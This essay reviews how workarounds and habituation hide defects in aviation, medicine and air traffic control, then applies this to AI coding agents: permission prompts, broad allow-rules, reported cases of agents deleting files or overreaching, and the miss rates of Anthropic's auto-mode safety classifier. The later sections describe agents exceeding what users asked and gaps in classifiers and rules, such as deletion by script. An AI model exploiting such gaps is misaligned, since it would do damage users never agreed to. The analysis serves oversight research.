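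A filter's training data matters as much as its accuracy. Clinicians' past responses are the easiest data to collect, but a filter trained to hide whatever they usually override would copy their mistakes. At the hospital that Nanji and colleagues studied, it could have learned to hide the kidney alerts that clinicians were wrong to override. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) instead looks for evidence that the patient has already tolerated the drug. With any method, a hospital can log the hidden alerts and have pharmacists check a sample of them for real dangers.

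## How workarounds hide defects and contribute to accidents

A hospital can count how often doctors override an alert, but many adaptations leave no such record. When a nurse scans a copied barcode on a doorjamb instead of a hard-to-read wristband, the log shows an ordinary check, and the people who buy the wristbands don't learn about the problem. Equipment can seem to work well for years because its users keep making up for its faults.

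### How an adaptation becomes a latent failure

A latent failure is a weakness that does no visible harm until other events combine with it. Woods and colleagues count brittle adaptations, which work in ordinary conditions but fail in unusual ones, as latent failures. On the steam locomotive Tangmere, for example, crews could cancel the brakes with a valve without harm until a train approached a red signal too fast.

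The trouble usually starts with a device that is poorly suited to the work. The people who use it are still responsible for the result, so they find a way to cope. They often cope so well that the designers see smooth operation and no reason to change the device. The defect remains, and eventually the workaround fails because someone is too busy or too new to the job to make it work.

Even then, investigators may not notice the defect. Woods and colleagues describe a study of all the incidents in one medical service over six months. When an incident involved a clumsy computer-based device, official reviewers concentrated on the individuals and their need to work around the device, and rarely considered how people had to interact with it.

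Woods and Sarter found that airlines were working around awkward automation. They also found that when designers saw evidence of trouble between crews and automation, they replied that the system had performed as designed and the pilots had been erratic. If airlines deal with a fault privately, its designers may not hear about it, and the next accident can look like strange behaviour by one crew.

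### The Airbus A320 and the number 33

Pilots of the Airbus A320 can set the autopilot to descend in one of two modes, by flight path angle or by rate of descent. They enter either number on the same display. On early A320s the two looked almost the same, so "33" could mean 3.3 degrees or 3,300 feet per minute.

An aircraft flying at 150 knots on a 3.3-degree path loses about 880 feet a minute. A pilot who enters 33 in the wrong mode therefore descends nearly four times as fast as intended.

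This is a mode error, in which somebody does the right thing for one mode while the device is in another. The pilot has typed the correct digits, so he has to check the label that shows the mode to catch the mistake. Woods and colleagues point out that modes change less often than most of what a crew watches, so busy pilots have little to prompt them to look.

British Airways had an incident of this kind soon after it began flying the A320. The pilots thought they had selected an angle, but the aircraft was following a rate of descent. A ground proximity warning sounded, and the pilots broke off the approach and climbed away. Another airline had recorded two similar incidents.

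In January 1992, an A320 of the French airline Air Inter hit a mountain while approaching Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The crew appears to have entered 33 for an angle of 3.3 degrees while the automation was in the other mode. They had less than a minute to notice the mistake. Other factors contributed. The aircraft had no ground proximity warning system, the kind of system that had alerted the British Airways crew.

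After the crash, British Airways' head of safety, Captain C. Seaman, learned that his own training captains had developed informal training to prevent this mistake. But the A320 pilots he met were reluctant to admit that the design might be at fault. Seaman said that the industry was "using the adaptability of the human being to make up for a shortfall".

The training captains' response was sensible, because an airline can't redesign a cockpit but can warn its pilots immediately. However, the warning protected only the pilots who received it, and they had to remember to check the mode when they were busy and most likely to forget. It had also spread so informally that the airline's own head of safety didn't know about it. It is unknown whether a formal complaint would have led Airbus to act before the Strasbourg crash, but an informal warning inside one airline gave the manufacturer little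 reason to. Airbus later changed the display to show the rate of descent with four digits, which made the two numbers much harder to confuse.

The precaution was also narrow. Training about the number 33 would not have helped the crew of another A320, which had crashed at Bangalore in 1990 after the pilot put the automation into a descent mode without realising it. Woods and colleagues suggest that he selected a lower altitude when the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target, which made the automation change modes by itself. The engines were idling, and the crew discovered the problem only ten seconds before impact. Woods and colleagues argue that investigators who treat each incident as a confusion between two particular modes will miss the general problem that pilots have too many modes to track and too little help tracking them.

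### How shortcuts spread

The A320 precaution was meant to make flying safer. Many other adaptations mainly save time or effort, and three researchers have written influential accounts of how these can spread until they become dangerous.

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, describes work as movement within three limits. The company goes bankrupt beyond one, the workload becomes unbearable beyond another, and the work becomes unsafe beyond the third. Workers have some freedom in how they do a job, so they keep trying small variations. Managers press for lower costs, and workers discover which methods take less effort. Both push the work towards the safety limit. A safety campaign pushes the other way, but only while it lasts.

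People may not notice how close they are to the limit, because hazardous workplaces have several defences and the loss of one has no visible effect. Suppose that a dangerous situation arises 1,000 times a year, and that each of three independent defences fails to stop it one time in 100. All three will fail together, causing an accident, about once in 1,000 years. If staff stop using one defence, there will be an accident about once in ten years, and a 61% chance of none in the next five. If another department then stops using a second defence, there will be about ten accidents a year. Each department has removed only one defence and may believe that two remain.

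Rasmussen finds this pattern in the 1987 capsizing of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* off Zeebrugge. People responsible for the ship's design, cargo, passengers, timetable and harbours had each made decisions that helped make the accident possible, and none of them could easily see the whole situation. He argues that without the final mistake, another would very likely have set off the accident later. *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* turned his account into a computer simulation, which reproduced the drift he described. This shows that his reasoning is consistent, but not how often real companies behave this way.

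*The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, explains how people can see a sign of danger and come to accept it. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986 after a seal in one of its booster rockets failed. Engineers had found damage to these seals after earlier flights, analysed it, judged the risk acceptable and recorded their decision through official channels. They came to expect damage that had once surprised them, and it became the baseline for their next decision. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. Rasmussen describes work moving closer to the limit, but in Vaughan's account people also change their minds about where the limit is. They may do so without breaking a rule or trying to save effort.

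Scott Snook's *Friendly Fire* (2000) describes what happens when several groups drift separately. Snook defines practical drift as "the slow steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". Each group adapts the rules to its own work but assumes that the others still follow them as written. This does little harm while the groups seldom depend on each other. In 1994, American fighter pilots shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. The helicopter crews and fighter pilots had come to use different radio frequencies in the same area, so they could not hear one another.

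The three accounts suggest different remedies. Rasmussen wants people to know where the safety limit is and to practise working near it, because he expects them to use up any extra margin a designer gives them. If Vaughan is right, knowing the limit isn't enough, and somebody from outside should review the problems the group has learned to accept. Snook's case suggests that groups which depend on each other need to compare what they actually do.

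### Warnings that people dismissed or switched off

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) examines at least six massive overdoses it gave between June 1985 and January 1987, which severely injured or killed the patients. The main causes were software errors and the manufacturer's poor engineering practices.

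The machine's warnings did little to help its operators. According to *The Operator Interface*, a section of the same investigation, some error messages consisted of the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64. The operator had to reset the machine completely after a serious fault, but could resume after one that the software classed as less serious by pressing the P key, for "proceed", up to five times before the machine required a reset.

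Operators met these messages often, and most had nothing to do with patients' safety. One operator later testified that she had become insensitive to them. At a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, in 1985, the machine paused and its display indicated that the patient had received no dose. The operator pressed P each time the machine paused, until it would no longer resume. The patient had in fact received a large overdose.

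Pressing P was a reasonable response to what the operator could see. Pauses were common and usually meant little, and the display showed that the treatment had not begun. The fault was that the same key dismissed both harmless and lethal problems, and the message did not distinguish between them. Because the operators kept the treatments going, the frequent pauses also looked like a nuisance rather than evidence that something was wrong with the machine.

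Even an injury did not always reveal the defect. In September 1985, the manufacturer modified the Therac-25 at a hospital in Yakima, Washington, because of the Hamilton overdose. In December, a woman treated there developed red stripes on her skin. The hospital continued her treatment, and nobody acknowledged a malfunction until more accidents had occurred.

An earlier model, the Therac-20, had a similar software error, but it also had separate hardware protection, so the error blew fuses instead of harming patients. This illustrates Rasmussen's point about multiple defences, because the hardware that protected patients also concealed the software fault. The Therac-25 relied much more on software for its safety.

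In the Therac-25 cases, individual operators dismissed warnings one at a time, but an organisation can also switch a warning off for everybody. In August 1997, Korean Air Flight 801 hit a hill while approaching Guam, killing more than 220 people. A ground-based system should have alerted air traffic controllers that the aircraft was too low, but the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had inhibited it over almost the whole area because it produced too many nuisance warnings. The NTSB attributed the crash mainly to how the crew flew the approach and listed the inhibited warning as a contributing factor. It found that the system would otherwise have alerted controllers about a minute before impact.

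The FAA's solution removed the true warnings along with the false ones. Controllers then had no warnings to override, so counting overrides would not have revealed that the true warnings were missing.

### The 2025 collision near Washington

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) describes in unusual detail both a warning and the working habits around it.

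A conflict alert began in the control tower 26 seconds before the collision, while the controller was talking to another helicopter. About six seconds later, he asked the Army helicopter crew whether they had the jet in sight, and then told them to pass behind it. The crew did not hear the words "pass behind" because someone on board had pressed a microphone switch at that moment. The instructor pilot replied that they could see the jet and asked to keep clear of it by eye, and the controller approved.

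The controller had therefore responded to the alert, but by asking a question. The rules called for a safety alert that gave a crew the other aircraft's position and, if feasible, told them what to do, such as turn or climb. The NTSB concluded that a standard safety alert could have allowed either crew to avoid the collision. Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, told a congressional committee that, in the agency's analysis, a question took less mental effort than a full safety alert, and the controller was handling 12 aircraft. He also expected the helicopter to stay clear, because its crew had said they could see the jet and this arrangement had worked many times before.

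Controllers at the airport often heard conflict alerts. In the half hour before the accident, an alert was audible during 18 of their radio transmissions, although some of these were the same alert continuing. The NTSB cites an estimate that 81% to 87% of such alerts are nuisances. The alert also looked and sounded the same whether the danger was slight or extreme. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Wilson, 2026), a presentation by the head of the investigation's human-performance group, lists desensitisation as a concern. But the controller's six-second response was fairly quick for somebody in the middle of another conversation, so the timing is weak evidence that he had learned to ignore alerts. He might have reacted more forcefully if alerts had been rare, or if this one had sounded more urgent. The NTSB recommended alerts that show how severe a conflict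 is.

The evidence of drift is stronger. Controllers at the airport kept helicopters and airliners apart mainly by having the helicopter pilots watch for the airliners. A pilot was supposed to see the particular aircraft before asking to do this. One Army instructor told investigators that he sometimes answered before he had seen the traffic, if he knew it was far away. The quick reply from the helicopter's instructor on the night of the accident suggests that he had the same habit. When he first said he could see the jet, it was about 6.5 nautical miles away and was one of five aircraft approaching in the dark.

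Controllers had a matching shortcut. Two months before the accident, FAA inspectors heard the tower, in a few cases, tell airliners that a helicopter had them in sight before the helicopter's crew had said so. The NTSB cites Vaughan and Rasmussen, but Snook's account fits this part especially well. Each group's habit saved a little time but was safe only if the other group did its job thoroughly.

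The safety limit was also hard for crews to judge. A helicopter flying at the 200-foot maximum along the river's eastern shore would pass only about 75 feet below a jet landing on the runway in use that night, and the gap was smaller farther out over the water. Three pilots from the helicopter's battalion told investigators they had assumed that the maximum altitudes on their routes kept them clear of airliners. Helicopters exceeded the maximum at some point on 260 of the 523 flights that investigators examined on this part of the route. Some crews may not have known they were too high, because permitted errors in their instruments could add up to about 100 feet.

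The tower's operations manager said that a habit of "just make it work" had become normal there. In June 2022, inspectors found 33 rule breaches by the second day of a visit and suspended the inspection to help the tower correct them. The NTSB concluded that the FAA had failed to recognise such results as evidence that controllers were having to compensate for a traffic problem.

### Whether adaptation prevents more accidents than it causes

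Many of the researchers who describe these dangers also think that adaptation does much to keep people safe. Woods and Sarter argue that badly designed automation causes so few accidents because pilots and airlines compensate for it. *Perspectives on Human Error* describes a 1947 study by Fitts and Jones, who found that military pilots misread instruments or operated the wrong control relatively often. Most of these mistakes did not end in a crash, partly because the pilots caught them in time. Rasmussen adds that civil servants can deliberately disrupt their offices by following every rule exactly.

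This view is very plausible, but nobody has counted the accidents that adaptations prevented. A low accident rate could mean that people compensate well for a defect, or that the defect seldom matters. Researchers could learn more in a simulator by comparing crews who use their own precautions with crews who fly strictly by the manual.

The answer also depends on how long the defect lasts. Suppose a fault would cause ten accidents in a year if nobody adapted to it, and the manufacturer would then fix it. If operators adapt so well that the fault causes only one accident every two years, but the manufacturer takes 20 years to notice, the total is still ten. These figures are invented, and a real manufacturer might notice much sooner. The example suggests that people should keep adapting but also report what they are adapting to, so that they need the workaround only until the fault is fixed.

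Reporting would also help with a weakness in the evidence, which is that accident investigators study cases that ended badly. Rasmussen points out that after any accident they can easily find somebody who broke a rule by following established practice. People depart from written procedures almost everywhere, so an investigator who looks for drift will probably find some. Finding drift isn't enough to show that it caused the accident, especially when the investigator already knows the outcome.

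Records of ordinary work partly correct the bias that comes from studying only accidents. Flight data from January 2018 to February 2025 show 4,067 occasions when an airliner and a helicopter on the two routes near the Washington airport came within 1,000 feet of each other, and 348 when they came within 500 feet. Almost all of these ended safely. Close encounters were therefore a regular part of the operation, but the data don't show how many came from pilots' and controllers' habits and how many from the design of the routes.

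The A320's record of known incidents before the Strasbourg crash was much shorter, with one at British Airways and two at another airline. That record left out every flight on which a pilot selected the wrong mode, then noticed and corrected it. An airline that asked its pilots to report those corrections would learn how often its precautions worked, and could show the manufacturer how often pilots needed them.

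## How developers adapt AI coding agents

Programmers can change much about the AI coding agents they use, including the settings that determine when an agent has to ask for permission. The pilots who knew about the A320's confusing display could warn one another about it but couldn't change it.

### What an agent does and when it asks

A coding agent combines a language model with tools for reading files, editing them and running commands. The programmer describes a task, such as fixing a bug. The model chooses an action, the agent's software carries it out, and the model uses the result to choose the next one. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) explain that this loop can repeat hundreds of times in one session. The agent usually has the same access to the computer as its user, so it can delete or copy almost anything the user can.

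Most agents ask the user before taking at least some actions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent systems and found that 15 asked for approval as they worked. Products differ in which actions need approval. OpenAI's Codex can edit any file in the project folder without asking. In manual mode, Anthropic's Claude Code reads files freely but asks before editing them or running most commands. Since August 2026, new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans have by default used an automatic check instead.

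A typical permission prompt in Anthropic's documentation contains a short description ("Run the test suite"), the exact command and a question about whether to proceed. The user can answer "yes", "no", or "yes, and don't ask again" for similar commands. For a command, "don't ask again" normally saves a rule that applies to every later session in that project. For a file edit, it lasts only until the session ends. The prompt doesn't list the files that the command will change. According to Wang and colleagues, a single task, such as reorganising a program's login code, can produce dozens of these prompts.

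### Settings that stop the questions

Many users have changed their settings to see fewer prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow-rule, which lets matching shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) run without a prompt. It also reports that 62% of users had clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command or used a mode that skips permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode.

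All of this is orthodox system tailoring, since Anthropic provided the options. But some of the rules permit almost anything. Anthropic says that 5% of users allow any shell command, and another 43% have rules that are essentially equivalent in practice. It is unclear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those who had written a rule, but even in the second case they would together make up nearly a quarter of active users.

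A rule can be much broader than it looks because it matches the text of a command, not its effects. For instance, a user might allow every command that begins with "python" so that the agent can run a few small scripts. But the rule also lets the agent run any other Python program, including one that deletes files. Some other tools launch further commands, so a rule that allows one of these tools also allows any command it launches. Even a rule for a single test command lets the agent run any code in the project's test files, which it may have just edited.

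Rules that forbid something have the opposite weakness. If a user blocks the usual command for deleting files, the agent can still delete them by writing a short script. Anthropic warns that blocking a command this way does not create a security boundary around the program the command runs.

Wang and colleagues point out that each "always allow" widens what an agent may do, and nothing systematically narrows it again. A developer who saves a rule to get through one tedious afternoon may still have it months later, when the agent is working on something more sensitive. Like a barcode that a nurse has stuck to a doorjamb, the rule can remain after the original problem has gone.

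### Reports of damaged files

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 in which one of 13 agents had damaged, deleted or leaked files, or had a flaw that could lead to this. They judged that problems with the user's review played a part in 105 of the reports. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent's actions through automatically. In 31, the approval prompt gave the user too little information to judge the action, and a few reports involved both problems.

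One of their examples shows how hard an approval prompt can be to read. A user asked Codex to replace one word in a file. The prompt displayed a dense one-line script that would check whether the file existed, replace the word and search the file for both words. The prompt also had an option to allow the editing command without asking in future. Short commands can be just as uninformative, because a user who approves "python3 setup.py" approves whatever code is in that file.

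Automatic approval appears in 80 of the reports (28%), but we can't tell whether it makes damage more likely without knowing how common it is when nothing goes wrong. Anthropic's figure of 25% of sessions is similar, but it describes one product in mid-2026, while the reports cover 13 products over two years and include attacks that security researchers demonstrated. Users are also more likely to publicise a dramatic loss than a minor one.

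The reports are better evidence of how damage happens. One user of the coding tool Cursor switched off its delete protection so that the agent could clear away duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. As with Tangmere's valve, somebody had disabled a protection for a sensible immediate purpose, and it was still disabled when it was needed. Users' decisions were only part of the problem, since weaknesses in the agents' own safeguards contributed to 218 of the reports, about twice as many as problems with user review.

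### Planning, watching and reviewing afterwards

Many developers who approve fewer actions individually still supervise the agent, but they tailor the task by checking its work at other times. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 69.2% said they interrupted, redirected or stopped an agent when necessary, and 52.3% said they reviewed its work at the end. About half said they set limits in advance, which is system tailoring. However, 40.2% said they let agents run with little active monitoring.

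Developers do some of their checking before the agent starts. Claude Code can present a plan for approval, and Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission requests. This may be partly because rejecting a plan is a normal way to ask for a better one. Most individual actions are also probably harmless, so a 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people aren't reading the requests. Still, a plan covers a whole task, so developers can compare it with what they wanted.

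Developers who interrupt a working agent mostly do so to correct its direction. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026, and 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. The most common reason, which 65% gave, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way. Only 34% said they had intervened because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Misunderstandings may be more common than dangerous commands. They are also easier to correct by interrupting, because a command can delete a folder before anyone can react.

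As people gain experience with coding agents, they seem to shift from approving each action to watching the agent work. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's finding that new Claude Code users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with roughly 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. The difference could also arise partly because people who dislike giving an agent so much freedom may stop using the product before they reach 750 sessions.

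Some developers run several agents at once, which makes it impractical to watch each one closely. In Vorwerck (2026), *Running auto mode in production*, Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, says he usually opens three or four sessions and checks in when he needs to. One of his agents worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and had three proposed code changes ready in the morning. He goes back to reviewing each action when the work affects other teams. An engineer at the software company Gusto does the same when an agent is working on live infrastructure. Anthropic chose these customers to promote its automatic check, so their accounts don't show how common these practices are.

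### Careful with code, less careful with actions

Reviewing the finished code can't catch everything an agent has done, because a command that reads a password file or deletes something outside the project may leave no trace in the code. Wu and colleagues found little sign that developers who review code carefully are also more careful about approving actions. Of the 105 developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference was small enough to be due to chance.

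Developers were most careful about secrets and other sensitive files, but 21% still often let agents read them without close review. For access to the internet and other outside services, the figure was 36%. Only 20% of all respondents logged or audited what their agents did, so most would have had trouble checking these actions later.

Developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review. Of this group, 70% often did so for at least one type of action, compared with 43% of those who reported no such awareness. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers on safety-critical systems also reported less careful approval than others for six of the seven types of action.

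These results don't show that learning about incidents makes people careless. Developers who give their agents more freedom may be more likely to run into problems and read about them. Some people also tend to choose higher ratings or tick more boxes throughout a survey, which can make unrelated answers appear connected.

Self-reports have other weaknesses. Wu and colleagues didn't ask about allow-rules, so they couldn't tell how many harmless actions a developer had approved in advance. Approving a familiar, low-risk action without close review can also be reasonable. People may also overstate how careful they are. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, but only 47.7% said they read the requests carefully. Both surveys relied on volunteers, so we can't tell from either how common these habits are among developers in general.

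### Twice as much code to review

At many companies, programmers submit a code change as a pull request, which a colleague has to review before the change becomes part of the product. The reviewer can comment on it, approve it or ask for revisions. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used company records to study what happened to these reviews as 802 developers at one software firm took up AI tools. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer had set a goal of doubling the number of completed pull requests per engineer within a year.

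Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The number of active developers also grew, so total pull requests rose 3.1-fold. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, which left about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed automatically rose to 84%.

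Almost all of the decline was in reviews with a written comment, which fell from 39% of pull requests to 21%. The share that a person approved without comment stayed at about half. A reviewer can read a pull request carefully and approve it without comment, but the median reviewer was now giving about twice as many of these approvals while still commenting on only about three pull requests a month.

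These percentages understate the change because the total grew so much. For every 100 pull requests before, there were 310 later. Reviewers as a group wrote comments on more of them than before, about 65 compared with 39, but the number that went without human review grew much faster, from 11 to about 99.

The extra code didn't cause an obvious drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reverted (undid) an earlier change fell slightly. In the next one or two weeks, developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But someone has to notice a defect before reverting it, and fewer people were examining the code. According to He and colleagues, these measures can miss defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain. Their results are good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but they can't rule out problems that take longer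 to appear.

### How much of this is a trade-off?

Hollnagel's efficiency-thoroughness trade-off explains a lot of this behaviour. People are likely to drop checks like permission prompts, especially if a code review will follow. One person Salerno and colleagues interviewed said that having to click every ten seconds "kind of defeats the point of being faster". Another described having three hours to deliver some work and deciding, "I'm not going to read anything".

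Developers also say they take more care when more is at stake. In the same survey, 76.6% checked more carefully when the agent asked to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 82.2% were more willing to grant permission when it worked in an isolated environment. Zhou's return to manual review for work that affects other teams fits this pattern. So does the behaviour of the overloaded reviewers, who each kept commenting on about as many changes as before but approved more of the others without comment.

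Habit seems to explain some of the other findings better. A third of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. This could be a considered response to an agent that had proved reliable, but one interviewee described seeing similar requests again and again until "I stopped caring", which sounds more like habituation.

Wu and colleagues found that differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave agents, while average differences between activities explained only 2.1%. If developers weighed each task separately, they should give an agent much more freedom to write documentation than to do security work, and activity would explain more of the variation. Most of the variation remained unexplained, and some of it may come from individuals adjusting to particular tasks in their own ways.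 Even so, many developers may choose a level of autonomy they find comfortable and mostly keep to it, which is easy when permission settings apply to a whole session or project.

The finding about risk awareness is the hardest to explain as a trade-off, because people who know that agents can do harm should see more value in checking. One possible reason they don't is that checking gives them little information. Zhong and colleagues describe an ordinary build command, which turns source code into a working program. If one of the project's components is malicious, the same command can also read the user's private login key. The prompt looks identical in both cases, so reading it more carefully does not make a developer safer.

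Better information might therefore make checking more worthwhile. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected diffs, which show what has changed in the code, were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action without close review. Careful developers may both inspect diffs and review risky actions closely, but a diff also gives a developer something specific to check.

Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that applies this idea to everything an agent does to files. It keeps the agent's changes separate until the user sees a list of them and accepts or discards them, and it asks in advance only about access to sensitive files. In eight of 11 test tasks with hidden side effects, agents that could see the effects of their commands noticed and reversed the damage. In the other three, YoloFS held the changes for the user to review. On 112 routine tasks, it interrupted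 the user less often than the existing approach, with the same success rate. A developer in a hurry could still accept a long list of changes without reading it, but could at least see which files were on it.

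## What human approval of AI actions catches, and what this means for oversight

When users accept an agent's changes, the record doesn't show whether they read them. Anthropic thinks the 97% approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts suggests that many users approve actions by reflex, but careful review could produce the same rate.

The approval rate alone doesn't show how well users catch dangerous requests. Suppose users see 1,000 requests, 30 of them dangerous, and reject 30. The approval rate is 97% whether they reject exactly the dangerous ones or choose 30 at random, but in the random case about 29 dangerous requests go ahead. If only one of the 1,000 requests were dangerous, users who made no mistakes would approve 99.9%. Telling these cases apart requires knowing which requests were dangerous, and one way to know is to plant some, as Anthropic did.

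### One dangerous command per tester

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, because only the text had changed.

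The testers rejected the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Anthropic also tried the same commands on auto mode, which many Claude Code users now have by default. It uses an AI model as a classifier that allows or blocks each action. Auto mode blocked 937 of the commands, or 89%.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
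| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Early in a session, testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts, they rejected about 5%, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Habituation would produce this pattern, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have clicked fastest from the start.

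Anthropic sells Claude Code, and it published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose from a bad command. In earlier laboratory studies of browser warnings, people clicked through much more often than they did in normal browsing, and the testers could likewise have approved more commands than they would in their own work. Some may instead have been more careful because they knew they were being evaluated. Developers working on their own code might well catch more than 14% of dangerous commands, but they would have to catch more than six times that share to match the classifier.

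Anthropic's results also leave out how often the testers rejected harmless commands. If they rejected 3% of all commands, as ordinary users do, they would have rejected about 30 of the dangerous ones without noticing the danger.

### What a second check adds

In this experiment, having both a person and a classifier check every action would have caught 943 commands: the classifier's 937 and six that only testers caught. The detection rate would have been 89.6%, compared with 13.6% for human review alone and 89.0% for the classifier alone.

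If the two checks had failed independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, the same 13.6% rate as for commands in general. Together, the two checks would then have caught 953. The testers actually caught six of the 116, or 5%, probably because some commands were hard for both the testers and the classifier to judge, for instance because their text gave little sign of what they would do. But if Anthropic used only a few different commands, the result could depend on one or two that both checks happened to miss.

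A second check therefore adds fewer catches than its own detection rate suggests, and it still takes time. If each tester answered 50 prompts at five seconds each, together they would have spent about 73 hours, or about 12 hours for each of the six extra catches. In ordinary use, dangerous commands are presumably much rarer than one per session, so each extra catch would take even longer. The experiment may also overstate what a person adds, because the testers had no earlier check to rely on.

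A person could add more by answering questions the classifier can't. Wang and colleagues argue that people have to take part in these decisions because only users know what they want. Even a highly capable model can't determine from "Fix this bug" whether it may restart a server. The kinds of mistakes the classifier makes lead to the same conclusion.

### The classifier's own trade-off

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, the agent can read files and edit those in the project folder without this check. Most other actions, such as running commands or fetching web pages, go to the classifier, which sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't talk the classifier into a bad decision.

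Auto mode also suspends users' broadest allow-rules, such as one that allows every Python command, because commands that match those rules would bypass the classifier. The rules apply again when the user leaves auto mode.

The classifier has two stages. The first decides quickly and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second reasons about it more carefully and may allow it. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 real actions from its employees, 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

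| | Harmless actions blocked | Real dangerous actions missed | Artificial leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. Suppose ten actions in 10,000 are dangerous. The first stage alone would block about nine of them, along with 849 harmless actions. Only about one block in 92 would be justified, and users would probably switch the check off. Both stages together would block about eight dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones, so about one block in six would be justified.

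A false alarm also does less harm in auto mode than in a permission prompt because the agent handles it first. The agent receives the classifier's reason for blocking the action and looks for a safer way to continue. Auto mode involves the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request) has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. The user could say in seconds whether they agree to that, so a prompt would be much more useful there than before a routine test.

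Anthropic said in March that auto mode was a big improvement for people who had been skipping all permission checks, but arguably worse for anyone who carefully reviewed every action. The August experiment suggests that few people review that carefully. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Evidence from real use also favours auto mode, but less clearly. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. But developers may choose manual approval for their riskiest work, which would raise the manual figure. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so if the safety system flags more trivial problems in auto mode, the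 auto mode figure will be lower even if auto mode prevents no harm.

A third test concerned prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in a web page or file to hijack an agent that reads it. Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, made 720 such attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But on average only 0.09% succeeded against Claude models with permission checks switched off. Because the models resisted nearly every attack even without those checks, the test could show very little about what auto mode adds.

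### Rules that users write in advance

People could avoid both constant prompts and a classifier's guesses by deciding beforehand what an agent may do. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this on 113 Americans who didn't work in the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the day's tasks. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading the user's bank transactions and buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

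One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, a model allowed eight harmless actions and passed the other ten to the user. The third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information.

| | People | Average prompts | Overreach blocked | Approval rate when asked about overreach |
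|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 34 | 18.0 | 60% | 40% |
| Automatic review first | 44 | 10.0 | 54% | 46% |
| Users' own rules | 35 | 10.9 | 40% | 67% |

The group with rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, its rate was 20 percentage points lower than that of the group asked to approve each action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). The 14.5-point gap between rules and automatic review was less certain and was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

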